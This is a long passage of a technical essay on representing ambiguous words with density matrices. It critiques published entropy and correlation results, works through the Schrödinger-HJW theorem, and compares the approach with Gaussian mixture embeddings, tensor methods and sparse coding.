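| bank | 0.21 | water 0.20, financial 0.16 | that overflows 0.19, that loans 0.18 |

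The entropy fell in all 20 cases, and *vessel that sails* became almost pure. Piedeleu and colleagues also checked informally which words the phrases resembled. *Queen that flies* was close to *bee*, *queen that rules* was closer to *palace*, and *water bank* was closer to *fish*. They present the experiment as preliminary, and they did not compare the results with those for unambiguous nouns, whose matrices might also become purer when modified.

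*Water bank* has the neighbours one would hope for, but its entropy is barely lower than that of *bank* (0.20 against 0.21). This can happen because a context can reverse which of two senses is more likely without changing the entropy, for example by changing their weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8.

Meyer and Lewis repeated the measurement on their four data sets. In multi-sense Word2DM, *run* has an entropy of 1.491, and "The family run the hotel" has an entropy of 0.144. Phaser lowered the average entropy from 0.953 to 0.468 on ML2008, where the only context is a subject, and from 1.340 to 0.029 on GS2012, where the context is four words. No other rule lowered entropy reliably, and with multi-sense Word2DM, Add raised it on every data set.

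Since Phaser also gave the best correlations, Meyer and Lewis see the two results as supporting each other. The scores of the individual models don't bear this out. These are the figures for Phaser on GS2012:

| Model | Entropy of verb | Entropy of phrase | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context2DM | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Word2DM | 0.140 | 0.005 | 0.074 |
| BERT2DM with SVD | 0.659 | 0.000 | −0.056 |
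| Multi-sense Word2DM | 1.340 | 0.029 | 0.500 |

The only model whose results match human judgments is the one that leaves the most entropy. Context2DM reaches an entropy of 0.000 on three of the four data sets, which counts as perfect disambiguation by that measure, but its correlations with human judgments there are 0.036, 0.005 and −0.006.

Accuracy can also improve as phrases become more mixed. On GS2011, Mult raises the average entropy of multi-sense Word2DM from 1.444 to 1.821 and the correlation from 0.187 to 0.286.

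### How entropy can fall for the wrong reason

Entropy depends only on the density matrix's eigenvalues, so it doesn't show which sense remains. If the matrix for *river bank* represented only the financial institution sense, its entropy would be 0, just as it would be for the correct sense.

Phaser can also lower entropy by replacing a word with its context word, which happens when the context word is nearly pure. Context2DM's matrices are nearly pure, which would explain both its zero entropies and its zero correlations. The subject acts last, so if *young woman* is almost pure, "young woman smooth long nail" and "young woman register long nail" both end up close to *young woman*.

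A context can even lower entropy without favouring either sense. Suppose a space has one dimension for finance, one for rivers, and one for places in general. Let the two senses of *bank* be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), scaled to length 1 and equally likely. Their cosine is 0.5 and the entropy of the mixture is 0.56. If a word like *nearby* multiplies the three dimensions by 0.1, 0.1 and 1, the senses become (0.1, 0, 1) and (0, 0.1, 1). They are still equally likely, but their cosine rises to 0.99 and the entropy falls to 0.03. The phrase looks unambiguous because the context emphasised what the senses have in common, but a hearer still wouldn't know which kind of bank is nearby.

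This could well affect the experiment with five nouns, where the sense vectors probably overlap a good deal. A better test would be to label the correct sense of each phrase and measure how much of the weight goes to it. Entropy could then be a useful supplement, as a measure of the model's confidence.

### Entropies above the maximum

Some of the entropies that Meyer and Lewis report are too high for the matrices they describe. A 17 × 17 density matrix can't have an entropy above ln 17 = 2.83, but the reported averages for multi-sense Word2DM with the Tensor rule are 4.012 on GS2011, 3.534 on GS2012 and 3.704 on KS2013.

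One possible cause is that the matrices didn't have trace 1. The paper mentions dividing by the trace only for Context2DM, while its algorithms for the other models end with BBᵀ or a sum of outer products. Without that division, the entropy formula gives misleading results. For example, a matrix with eigenvalues 0.01 and 0.01 is an even mixture of two directions, with a true entropy of 0.693, but the formula gives 0.092 if the eigenvalues aren't normalised first. Phaser tends to shrink a matrix each time it acts, so missing normalisation could make its results look purer than they are.

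Another possibility is that the Tensor rule produced larger matrices than the paper's formula implies. An older method for transitive verbs multiplies the verb entry by entry with the subject, does the same with the object, and takes the tensor product of the two results. With density matrices, this gives a 289 × 289 matrix whose entropy is the sum of the two parts' entropies and can reach 2 × 2.83 = 5.67.

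The reported numbers fit this second explanation well. ML2008 has no objects, so the older method would be identical to Mult on that data set. The Tensor and Mult columns for ML2008 do match to three decimals for every density-matrix model, in both correlations and entropies, which we would not expect from the paper's formula. Multi-sense Word2DM has an entropy of 1.751 there, and two parts of that size would give about 3.5. The verbs alone never average more than 1.444, below the maximum of ln 5 = 1.609 for a normalised matrix with five columns.

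If this is right, the impossible values come from a mismatch in the description of one rule, and Phaser's entropies, none of which is above 0.468, are probably sound. But matrices that were normalised for measuring entropy may not have been normalised for measuring similarity, and that could make a substantial difference to Phaser's correlations.

When *value* is a pure state with the vector u, Phaser turns any verb matrix V into the outer product of u with itself, multiplied by uᵀVu, which measures how well the verb fits *value*. Suppose this number is 0.6 for *slump*, 0.5 for *decline* and 0.05 for *slouch*. If the program rescales the phrases, all three have the same matrix, so "value slump" has a similarity of 1 to both "value decline" and "value slouch". If it doesn't, the similarities are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for *decline* and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for *slouch*.

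The second result is in the right order, but *slump* didn't affect the order because its factor of 0.6 is the same in both products. *Decline* scores higher only because values decline more often than they slouch, and it would have just as strong an advantage if the original verb were *soar*. A high correlation could therefore partly reflect how natural each landmark phrase sounds. This example is extreme because the word matrices in multi-sense Word2DM aren't pure, but its phrase matrices end up nearly pure. Reporting the correlations with and without rescaling would show how much the effect matters.

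### A harder test with metaphors

In 2024, Owers and colleagues tested whether the same trained matrices could handle conventional metaphors. They gave each of 171 sentences with a metaphorical verb an apt and an inapt paraphrase. For "He showered her with presents", the apt paraphrase is "He gave her presents" and the inapt one is "He sprinkled her with presents". To make the inapt versions, they usually replaced the verb with a synonym of its most common sense in WordNet, which tends to be literal.

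Ten people rated all 171 triples, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.589. The models scored far lower. The best of 66 density-matrix scores was 0.106, for a ten-sense version of multi-sense Word2DM with Mult on full sentences. The same combination scored −0.061 on shortened sentences. GloVe scored 0.074 with Mult, and the sentence encoders SBERT and InferSent scored close to 0.

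Even 0.106 is weak evidence of any ability. That score is based on 172 of the 342 pairs, because the researchers dropped pairs containing words missing from a model's vocabulary. With 172 pairs, a correlation of 0.106 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.25. It is also unsurprising for the best of 66 attempts to score that high if the true correlations are all near 0.

The verb alone does worse than chance, with correlations from −0.21 to −0.25 for the four multi-sense versions. The test produces this result because the inapt paraphrase matches the verb's most frequent sense, so a model without context will score it higher. Composition brings most scores up to around 0. Owers and colleagues see this as a sign that context helps, but the nouns may just dilute the verb's influence. Both paraphrases usually contain the same nouns, so adding them makes the two more alike without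 favouring the apt one.

The results also depended on which word acted on the other. In the five-sense cosine version, Fuzz scored −0.173 when the verb acted on the noun and 0.038 when the noun acted on the verb. Owers and colleagues suggest that a metaphorical verb acting as operator imposes its most common sense on the phrase, when the noun should change the verb instead. For example, a hearer can tell from *presents* what kind of showering is meant. This idea is sensible, but the score only improved from clearly wrong to about chance.

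The metaphor results give a second, clearer example of lower entropy without higher accuracy. With the noun as operator, Phaser left less entropy than Fuzz in all eight models but had a lower correlation in every one.

### Word sense disambiguation in 2025 and 2026

The BERT and InferSent baselines from 2020 provide little evidence of what language models can do now. Recent work mostly tests current models on word sense disambiguation, where a system chooses the sense of a marked word in a sentence from a dictionary's list. For years the best specialised systems chose correctly about 79 to 83% of the time on the standard English test sets, which use WordNet's fine-grained senses.

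Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, tested 57 language models on a corrected version of such a test. The strongest models scored close to 95%, with a maximum of 95.6%, and the top three model families were statistically indistinguishable. They report that in early 2025 GPT-4o only matched ConSeC, one of the best specialised systems, at about 83%. On a sample of 400 items, GPT-4o scored 82.5% and a human expert scored 91.25%.

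Part of the rise comes from better labels. To correct the test, a panel of models flagged suspicious items and three lexicographers reviewed them independently, which led to 211 changed labels and 56 deleted items. Because models chose what to review, the corrections may have removed more of the errors that lowered models' scores than of those that raised them. But the labels clearly mattered, because when Philippov and colleagues also had language models relabel the main training corpus, older specialised systems retrained on it improved by several points on tests that had not been relabelled.

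The lexicographers often disagreed on the hard items. Their agreement was 0.537, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best models did somewhat worse than the experts at choosing between WordNet's fine-grained senses. When Philippov and colleagues merged similar senses into broader ones, a top model was statistically equivalent to the experts under three of the four groupings they tried. It's also unclear how finely density-matrix models should divide a polysemous word's related senses.

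Rare senses are still hard for language models, at least those that aren't at the frontier. *Inspicio* (2026), a paper on finding word senses in historical languages, lists them among the consistent failures in earlier studies, and notes that accuracy rises with model size and depends on the wording of the prompt. Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026), in *BALANCER*, give the example of "The final shot was delayed due to instability in the upper-stage ignition sequence", where *shot* means a rocket launch, not a gunshot. Small language models that they trained on general disambiguation data improved on ordinary tests but got worse on two sets of difficult items, one of which contained rare and specialised senses.

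To address this, they search for the same number of example sentences for every plausible sense and show them all to the model before it chooses. This gave the best results so far on both difficult sets. The models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how often the strongest models of 2026 make such mistakes.

Density matrices have the same problem with rare senses. *Muddy* made the river sense of *bank* more likely than the financial sense when their initial weights were 0.3 and 0.7, but with initial weights of 0.05 and 0.95, the financial sense would still have a weight of 0.68 after Phaser. Starting from equal weights would give the river sense 0.9. Showing a language model equal numbers of examples has a similar purpose, although nobody can read the model's initial weights from a table.

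These accuracies can't be compared with the correlations for density matrices because the tasks differ. Meyer and Lewis left word sense disambiguation for future work. The language models also had a considerable advantage, as Philippov and colleagues acknowledge, because they were given the list of possible senses.

Most density-matrix methods start without such a list and have to discover the senses from text, so they are better compared with word sense induction, the task of grouping a word's occurrences by meaning without a dictionary. Progress on that task has been slower, and *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (March 2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

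## Can the separate senses be read back out of the matrix?

The senses usually can't be recovered from the density matrix alone, because many lists of senses and probabilities add up to the same matrix. The matrix still contains some information about the senses, and we can recover more if we have candidate sense vectors.

### Different senses, same matrix

The matrix for *bank* doesn't determine which vectors were mixed to produce it. The earlier mixture gives money = (1, 0) a weight of 0.7 and river = (0, 1) a weight of 0.3, so its matrix has 0.7 and 0.3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. An equal mixture of (0.837, 0.548) and (0.837, −0.548) produces the same matrix, because the off-diagonal entries of their outer products, 0.458 and −0.458, cancel. The first of these vectors is a weighted sum of money and river, the kind of representation the mixture was supposed to replace.

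A general rule links all such lists. Suppose one list has the vectors v₁, v₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and another has w₁, w₂, … with probabilities q₁, q₂, …. If one list is shorter, zero vectors fill it up. The two lists give the same density matrix exactly when, for every i,

√qᵢ wᵢ = uᵢ₁√p₁ v₁ + uᵢ₂√p₂ v₂ + …

where the numbers uᵢⱼ form an orthogonal matrix, a square matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. (With complex numbers, the matrix is unitary.) In the *bank* example, every u is 1/√2 except for one, which is −1/√2.

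Lists linked in this way give the same density matrix. If B is the matrix with columns √p₁v₁, √p₂v₂ and so on, then ρ = BBᵀ. The rule replaces B with BUᵀ, so the new density matrix is BUᵀUBᵀ, which equals BBᵀ because UᵀU is the identity matrix.

To prove the converse, that no other lists work, we compare a list with the eigenvectors eⱼ of ρ and their nonzero eigenvalues λⱼ. Let uᵢⱼ = √pᵢ(vᵢ · eⱼ)/√λⱼ. The dot product of columns j and k is then eⱼᵀρeₖ/√(λⱼλₖ), which is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Such a matrix therefore links every list to the eigenvectors, so any two lists are also linked to each other.

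Erwin Schrödinger published most of this theorem in 1936, remarking that it was "certainly not well known". Other physicists later rediscovered it, including Hughston, Jozsa and Wootters in 1993, as Kirkpatrick recounts in *The Schrödinger-HJW Theorem*.

The theorem implies that any direction in the space that the senses span appears in some list that produces the same matrix. For example, the matrix of *bank* is also 0.42 times the outer product for *flood insurance*, (1, 1)/√2, plus 0.58 times the outer product for (0.919, −0.394).

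The matrix doesn't fix the probabilities either. In *Probability distributions consistent with a mixed state*, Nielsen proved that a set of probabilities is possible if and only if, for every k, its k largest members add up to no more than the sum of the k largest eigenvalues. If *bank* has two senses, the more common one can therefore have any probability from 0.5 to 0.7. Nielsen also showed that every density matrix can be written as a mixture of equally likely vectors.

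### Two senses with a cosine of 0.6

One way to choose one list is to use the eigenvectors as senses and the eigenvalues as their probabilities. This works for *bank* because its money and river senses are perpendicular, but fails when senses overlap.

Suppose a word has two equally likely senses, a = (0.894, 0.447) and b = (0.894, −0.447), whose cosine is 0.6. The senses share the first coordinate and differ only in the sign of the second. The density matrix has 0.8 and 0.2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are the sum a + b and the difference a − b, each scaled to length 1. The same is true for any two equally likely senses with a cosine c between 0 and 1, and the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 for the sum and (1 − c)/2 for the difference.

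The leading eigenvector, which has a cosine of 0.894 with both senses, is thus the blended vector that the method was meant to avoid. The other eigenvector has cosines of 0.447 and −0.447 with them, so it represents the contrast between the senses, not a sense itself.

At least three quite different words could have this matrix:

| Senses | Probabilities | Shannon entropy of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
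| (0.894, 0.447) and (0.894, −0.447) | 0.5 each | 0.693 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.500 |
| (1, 0), (0.837, 0.548) and (0.837, −0.548) | 1/3 each | 1.099 |

Shannon entropy uses the same formula as von Neumann entropy, but with the probabilities of the senses in place of the eigenvalues. All three words have the same matrix, so they all have a von Neumann entropy of 0.500. As Nielsen notes, von Neumann entropy never exceeds the Shannon entropy of any list that produces the matrix. It is therefore only a lower limit on a hearer's uncertainty about the sense. It also combines the number of senses, their probabilities and the distances between them in one figure.

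The problem also arises with realistic numbers. For *vessel*, with the earlier 80 to 20 split between ships and blood vessels and the estimated cosine of 0.77, the leading eigenvector would have a cosine of 0.99 with the ship sense and 0.84 with the blood-vessel sense. The other eigenvector would have a cosine of only about 0.54 in absolute value with the blood-vessel sense, so someone who treated the eigenvectors as senses would find the ship sense but not the blood-vessel sense.

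### When the eigenvectors are the senses

The eigenvectors recover the senses if the senses are perpendicular and their probabilities are all different. If two perpendicular senses are equally likely, every direction in the plane containing them is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so a program that computes eigenvectors returns an arbitrary pair of these directions.

Nearly meeting the conditions isn't always enough. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 and the cosine between the senses is only 0.1, the leading eigenvector is again a blend, with a cosine of 0.80 to the more common sense and 0.67 to the other. The eigenvectors are most useful for a word with one dominant sense and rarer senses that share almost none of its contexts.

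### What the matrix does show

Some quantities are the same for every list of senses that could have produced the matrix. They include the word's score tr(ρP) along a chosen direction, the eigenvalues, which determine how mixed the word is, and the subspace that the senses span. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is the dimension of this subspace, so the word must have at least that many senses. It may have more, as in the table's example with three senses in two dimensions.

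The senses can't be identified by their scores. In the example with a cosine of 0.6, a and b each score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68, but their blend scores 0.8. The highest-scoring direction is always the leading eigenvector, which here is the blend. The scores of a and b also add up to 1.36, so they can't be the probabilities of the two senses.

If someone already has a sense vector t, from a dictionary for example, its probability can be calculated as

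1/(tᵀρ⁻¹t)

where ρ⁻¹ is the inverse of ρ, taken within the subspace that the senses span. For a, this gives 1/(0.8/0.8 + 0.2/0.2) = 0.5, which is correct. The formula requires that no sense vector is a weighted sum of the others. It doesn't check whether t is really a sense, however. For the blend (1, 0) it gives 0.8, the largest weight that the blend has in any list. The matrix can therefore supply probabilities for a trusted list of senses, but it can't supply the list.

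### The eigenvectors of "bank" and "fiction"

In *Quantum Inspired Word Representation and Computation*, Li, Hu and Wu (2020) looked for aspects of meaning in the eigenvectors of trained matrices. They gave every word a symmetric matrix and trained it on Wikipedia text with skip-gram's objective, replacing the dot product with the trace of the product of two matrices.

To compare the matrices fairly with vectors, they matched the number of parameters. A symmetric 24 × 24 matrix has 300 independent entries, so they compared it with vectors of 300 numbers. The test was to complete analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to …". These are the percentages of correct answers:

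| Test set | Vector, 300 numbers | Matrix, 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, syntactic | 64.59 | 65.55 |
| Google, semantic | 74.79 | 74.68 |
| BATS, inflection | 61.11 | 62.28 |
| BATS, derivation | 12.74 | 12.81 |
| BATS, encyclopedic | 38.50 | 38.79 |
| BATS, lexicographic | 9.97 | 10.56 |

The matrices scored higher in 20 of 24 comparisons across four sizes and six test sets, but 23 of the 24 differences were smaller than 1.5 percentage points.

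Li and colleagues then listed the words most similar to each eigenvector of *bank* and *fiction*. The three nearest words were:

| Eigenvalue (*bank*) | Nearest words | Eigenvalue (*fiction*) | Nearest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.633 | receivership, liquidation, bankrupt | −0.550 | explored, exploring, spin-offs |
| −0.357 | equatorial, China, Yucatán | −0.477 | comedies, novelists, Ziegfeld |
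| −0.297 | Denmark's, Sweden's, biggest | −0.247 | whirlpool, eau, racetrack |
| −0.092 | Campbells, Taylors, wayside | −0.112 | carving, vase, dinghy |
| 0.012 | Anzac, 42,000, 111th | −0.016 | 1603, 1604, 1651 |
| 0.185 | 0.08, 1.13, 0.06 | 0.192 | Ettore, mle, ddr |
| 0.361 | integrity, plaintiff's, deeds | 0.301 | rotten, inaccuracies, tracts |
| 0.459 | Gazprom, bank's, Markov | 0.518 | astronaut, observer, skeptic |

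Li and colleagues conclude that the eigenvectors capture different aspects of a word's meaning, and that those with eigenvalues larger in absolute value matter more. Some of the lists support this. For *bank*, one list is about insolvency and another is about law. For *fiction*, one is about comedy and theatre, and another consists of types of people, who could be characters in a story.

Other lists are harder to interpret. The paper describes one list for *bank*, apparently the one that starts with *Denmark's*, as bank names, but its only clear bank name is *NatWest*. The *Gazprom* list includes *Nasdaq* and *ticker*, but also *telescope*, *Sputnik* and *KGB*. None of the eight lists is about rivers, although *river* and *canal* are among the nearest neighbours of the full matrix. The years near *fiction* form a coherent list with no clear connection to any sense of the word, so coherence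 alone doesn't show that an eigenvector represents part of a word's meaning.

### Why these matrices are really vectors

The matrices that Li and colleagues trained aren't density matrices as defined here, because they have negative eigenvalues. Li and colleagues justify this by noting that physicists such as Dirac and Feynman considered negative probabilities, and they say that allowing them makes the representation more flexible. The eigenvalues of *bank* add up to −0.36 instead of 1. Their squares add up to 1, as the squared components of a unit vector do.

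In fact, without the condition on eigenvalues, each matrix is equivalent to a vector. Take two symmetric 2 × 2 matrices, one with a and d on the diagonal and b off it, the other with a′, d′ and b′. The trace of their product is

aa′ + 2bb′ + dd′

which is the ordinary dot product of (a, √2b, d) and (a′, √2b′, d′). The trained 24 × 24 matrices are therefore word2vec vectors of 300 numbers arranged in a square, with the off-diagonal numbers rescaled. Li and colleagues give this as the reason for the similar accuracy. It also means that similarities can be negative, unlike in Word2DM.

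This equivalence makes the eigenvectors harder to trust. Applying the same rotation or reflection to every word's vector of 300 numbers leaves the dot products, and so the training objective, unchanged, but it can change the eigenvectors completely. For example, exchanging the first two numbers in (a, √2b, d) for every word turns the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) into one with rows (0, 0.707) and (0.707, 0). Its eigenvalues change from 1 and 0 to 0.707 and −0.707. The objective therefore provides no basis for preferring one set of eigenvectors to another. A useful control, which Li and colleagues don't report, would be to show people the neighbours of the eigenvectors and of randomly chosen directions, without saying which are which, and ask which lists are more coherent.

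They also tested a new way to solve analogies. The usual method for "a is to b as c is to …" looks for the word closest to x = b − a + c. They instead scored each candidate d by

(d · x)² + α[(d · b)² − (d · a)² + (d · c)²]

The term in square brackets treats the three words like parts of a mixture, and α sets its weight. With 24 × 24 matrices, the score on the Google syntactic set rose from 65.55% to 67.61% at α = −0.4. But ordinary vectors of 300 numbers also improved, from 64.59% to 66.92% at α = −0.3, so the gain doesn't depend on representing words as matrices. The best α was usually positive for the smallest models and negative for those with 300 parameters. The paper mentions no separate data for choosing α, so some of the improvement may come from picking the best of many values on the test questions.

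### Representations that keep the senses apart

The simplest solution is to keep the sense vectors separate. In multi-sense Word2DM, they are the columns of a matrix B, and the last step merges them by computing A = BBᵀ. Meyer and Lewis train each column on different contexts, so the columns can differ meaningfully, but A alone doesn't determine which columns produced it. A program that stores B can still compute A whenever a composition rule requires it. With five senses, B also takes less space, because it has 5 × 17 = 85 entries, while a symmetric 17 × 17 matrix has 153 independent entries.

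Storing B wouldn't help with plain Word2DM, whose training doesn't match columns with senses.

Another family of models represents each word as a probability distribution over points in space. *Word Representations via Gaussian Embedding* (Vilnis and McCallum, 2014) uses Gaussian distributions, each with a centre (the mean) and a spread in each direction (the covariance). Ambiguous words and words for broad concepts, such as *mix*, *mind* and *graph*, got larger spreads than specific words such as *electroclash*. As with density matrices, a large spread can therefore indicate either ambiguity or generality.

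Athiwaratkun and Wilson (2017), in *Multimodal Word Distributions*, gave each word several Gaussians, usually two, with probabilities that add up to 1:

f(x) = p₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + p₂N(x; μ₂, Σ₂)

Here N(x; μ, Σ) is the height at point x of a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. To compare two words, the model multiplies their distributions at every point and integrates. The resulting similarity is the average overlap over all pairs of senses, weighted by the senses' probabilities, much like tr(ρσ) for density matrices. For two words that occur near each other, training raises the logarithm of this similarity until it exceeds the logarithm for one of them paired with a random word by a set margin.

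The senses of *bank* are easy to find in this model. One component has neighbours such as *river*, *confluence* and *waterway*, and the other has *banking*, *banker* and *Citibank*. With a single Gaussian per word, all the listed neighbours of *bank* are financial. The cosine similarity between *stone* and one component of *rock* is 0.586, compared with only 0.029 between *stone* and *rock* in the model of Vilnis and McCallum.

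The components don't always match separate senses, because the number of components is fixed in advance. For example, *stone* has two components, one near *slab* and *stonework* and the other near *carving* and *relic*. With three components, *cell* splits into phones, prisons and biology, but Athiwaratkun and Wilson found that using three components instead of two made little difference to overall performance.

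Readable senses didn't always improve the results. On WordSim-353, a standard set of word pairs, the rank correlation with human ratings (times 100) rose from 70.9 with one Gaussian to 73.5 with two. On a set designed for ambiguous words in sentences, it fell from 64.7 to 62.7. But the model was scored there on the closest pair of senses, ignoring the sentences, so this test doesn't measure how well it chooses a sense in context.

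Two later models build on this one. *Probabilistic FastText for Multi-Sense Word Embeddings* (Athiwaratkun, Wilson and Anandkumar, 2018) computes the means from fragments of a word's spelling, so even rare or misspelt words get useful representations. *Learning Multi-Sense Word Distributions using Approximate Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2019) uses a different measure of similarity and reports better results on word similarity and entailment.

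Gaussian mixtures have a further advantage over density matrices, which is that their components can in principle be recovered from the combined distribution f alone. Statisticians call such a model identifiable. Two finite Gaussian mixtures are equal only if they have the same number of components, with the same probabilities, means and covariances. Henry Teicher established this in 1963, and *A Wasserstein-type distance in the space of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2019) includes a proof. Mixtures of infinitely many Gaussians can lack this property, according to *Identifiability of infinite location-scale Gaussian mixtures* (2026). Identifiability doesn't guarantee that training finds the right components, or that they match the senses in a dictionary.

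### Why squares lose the senses

A density matrix does not determine the list of senses because it contains only second moments, which are averages over the senses of products of two vector entries. Third moments, which average products of three entries, can distinguish lists that have the same density matrix.

One word in the table above has the equally likely senses (0.894, 0.447) and (0.894, −0.447). Another has the senses (1, 0) and (0, 1), with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average square of the second entry is 0.2 for both words, but the average cube is 0 for the first word, since 0.447³ and (−0.447)³ cancel, and 0.2 for the second.

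Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models*, turned this difference into a practical method. One version works in two steps:

1. Use the second moments to find a transformation that makes the senses perpendicular. For a density matrix, this is multiplication by ρ^(−1/2), the inverse of its square root. In the example with a cosine of 0.6, it turns the directions of the two senses into (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.
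2. Apply the same transformation to the third moments and look for directions t in which the average of (t · v)³ has a peak, where v stands for the transformed sense vectors. In the example, the average is 1.41 along each sense and only 1 halfway between them.

A density matrix contains enough information for the first step but not the second. The transformation makes the matrix's eigenvalues all equal, so every set of perpendicular directions fits equally well. *Efficient Learning of Mixed Membership Models* (2017) calls this the "well-known rotation problem" and notes that third moments solve it under mild conditions.

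*An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2016) works out how much data such problems require. It considers groups of observations, where each group comes from a single component. For an ambiguous word, a group could be the words around one occurrence, assuming that each sense has its own distribution of context words and that the context words are drawn independently from it. Pairs of context words then give second moments, and triples give third moments.

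They proved that triples are enough to identify the components if no component is a weighted sum of the others, but that pairs are not always enough. Groups of four are needed to rule out explanations with more components too.

Pairs are enough, however, if the components are "jointly irreducible", as they are, for example, when each sense has at least one context word that never occurs with any other sense. Suppose *loan* occurs only with the financial sense of *bank* and *fishing* only with the river sense, while *street* occurs with both. In any alternative list, each vector is a combination of the two senses. A combination that subtracts one sense would give *loan* or *fishing* a negative frequency, which is impossible, so all the u's in the rule that links lists must be zero or positive. Columns without negative numbers can be perpendicular only if no row has a nonzero entry in both,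 so each vector in the new list is one of the original senses.

Even overlapping senses can therefore sometimes be recovered from a density matrix built from word frequencies, such as the matrices of Piedeleu and colleagues. This requires looking for vectors without negative entries instead of using the eigenvectors. In a corpus of 2 billion words, though, few context words are likely to occur with only one sense. Trained embeddings contain negative numbers, so they need a different constraint, such as the one that sparse coding uses to find senses in ordinary word vectors.

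### Is there a correct list of senses?

Physicists don't regard the missing list as a defect. Suppose one machine produces electrons that are half spin up and half spin down, and another produces electrons that are half spin left and half spin right. Both have the same density matrix. In *Why state of quantum system is fully defined by density matrix*, Nenashev (2016) proved that the probability of every result of any measurement depends only on the density matrix, so no one can tell the machines apart by testing the electrons. The proof assumes, among other things, that a state vector describes a system completely and that information can't travel without physical interaction.

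The best defence of density matrices is the same argument applied to words. In the doubled version of DisCoCat, a sentence's matrix depends on each word only through that word's density matrix, so two lists of senses with the same matrix produce the same result in every sentence and every comparison. If a word's meaning is just what it contributes to sentences, neither list is more correct than the other, and choosing one would add distinctions that are not part of the meaning.

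This is fairly convincing for polysemy, since dictionaries and linguistic tests disagree about where related senses begin and end.

It is much less convincing for homonymy. People can read 100 occurrences of *bank* and count how many are about rivers, and that count doesn't depend on how a model represents the word. A word with two equally common senses would give a clearly different count from a word with an 80 to 20 split, even if their density matrices were identical.

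The comparison with physics also leaves out some of the evidence in text. Nenashev's result doesn't rule out learning more from three electrons known to share the same state, because the three together have their own, larger density matrix. Similarly, a single occurrence of *bank* often has three or more informative words around it. The corpus therefore contains the information that would separate the senses, but reducing each word to a density matrix discards it.

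## How well can senses be separated in ordinary embeddings and language models?

The simplest alternative to a density matrix is an ordinary word vector, which is roughly an average of the word's sense vectors. An algorithm that uses the whole vocabulary can often recover the sense vectors from this average. Another alternative is a language model, which computes a new vector for every occurrence of a word. Simple classifiers can sort many of these occurrences by sense.

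### Taking a static vector apart

Arora and colleagues derive the average from a simplified model of how text is generated. The model draws a topic vector c from a Gaussian distribution and then picks a few words independently. A word with vector v is picked with probability proportional to exp(c · v), so a topic vector that points towards finance makes *loan* and *mortgage* likely.

Under this model, a word's vector is approximately a linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it, and the transformation is the same for every word. If 80% of the contexts of *bank* are financial, they contribute 80% of that average. Linear transformations preserve weighted averages, so the vector for *bank* is about 0.8 times the vector its financial sense would have on its own, plus 0.2 times the vector for its river sense. To test whether one transformation works for every word, the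 researchers learned it from two thirds of the words and used it to predict the vectors of the rest. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96 with the real GloVe vectors.

They also tested real ambiguous words. For each sense of a word, they computed a vector from WordNet's definition and example sentences, then measured how close the word's own vector was to the space spanned by its sense vectors. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76 for three kinds of embedding. A random vector of 300 numbers would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the space spanned by three others. However, WordNet's example sentences usually contain the word itself, which would raise the cosine unless the researchers left it out.

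Knowing that a vector is an average doesn't reveal what went into it. The vector (0.8, 0.2) is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1), but it is also 0.5 × (1, 0.4) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0), and infinitely many other pairs would fit. Arora and colleagues solve this by taking all the words apart together. They write the vector of each word w as

v = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + error

where the vectors A₁, A₂ and so on, called discourse atoms, are the same for the whole vocabulary. Each word has its own coefficients α, and at most five of them can be nonzero. The program chooses the atoms and the coefficients to make the total squared error as small as possible. This technique is called sparse coding. For vectors of 300 numbers trained on Wikipedia, about 2,000 atoms worked best.

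Analyzing the words together narrows down the possible directions. Suppose several words, such as *bank*, mix finance and rivers in different proportions. Their vectors lie in one plane, and many pairs of directions in that plane could describe them. Other words, such as *stock* (shares, broth), mix finance and cooking and lie in a second plane. The two planes cross along a single line, the finance direction. A program that has to describe the whole vocabulary with few atoms does best to place one along that line, because both groups of words can use it.

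The five atoms for *tie* have neighbours such as *trousers* and *blouse*; *season* and *teams*; *scoreline* and *goalless*; *wires* and *cables*; and *operatic* and *soprano*. The first four match recognisable uses of the word. Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often mistakes, because every word is allowed five atoms. But the atoms are not arbitrary, since a large share came out nearly the same when the researchers repeated the procedure from different random starting points. Most coefficients were also positive, although no rule required it, as expected if the vectors are averages.

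In the most direct test, which resembles a police line-up, the program was given an ambiguous word and 20 lists of eight related words, and had to pick the lists that described real senses of the word. For *bat*, one correct list includes *nocturnal*, *wing* and *cave*, and another includes *hitting*, *ball* and *cricket*. When the program picked four lists, 65% of its picks were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Random picks would score about 18% and 20%. Arora and colleagues gave people the same test, and the program did about as well as the non-native English speakers. To choose lists, the program used each word's own vector as well as the atoms, because 2,000 atoms are too few to distinguish all the senses in WordNet.

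Sparse coding therefore makes a static vector fairly easy to inspect, because it gives a short list of senses and a coefficient for each that roughly reflects how often the sense occurs. Density matrices could be made easier to inspect in the same way, by requiring every word's matrix to be a weighted sum of outer products from one shared list. This would rule out many of the alternative lists that fit a single matrix equally well. Piedeleu and colleagues and Meyer and Lewis instead give each word its own sense vectors.

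### Feature superposition

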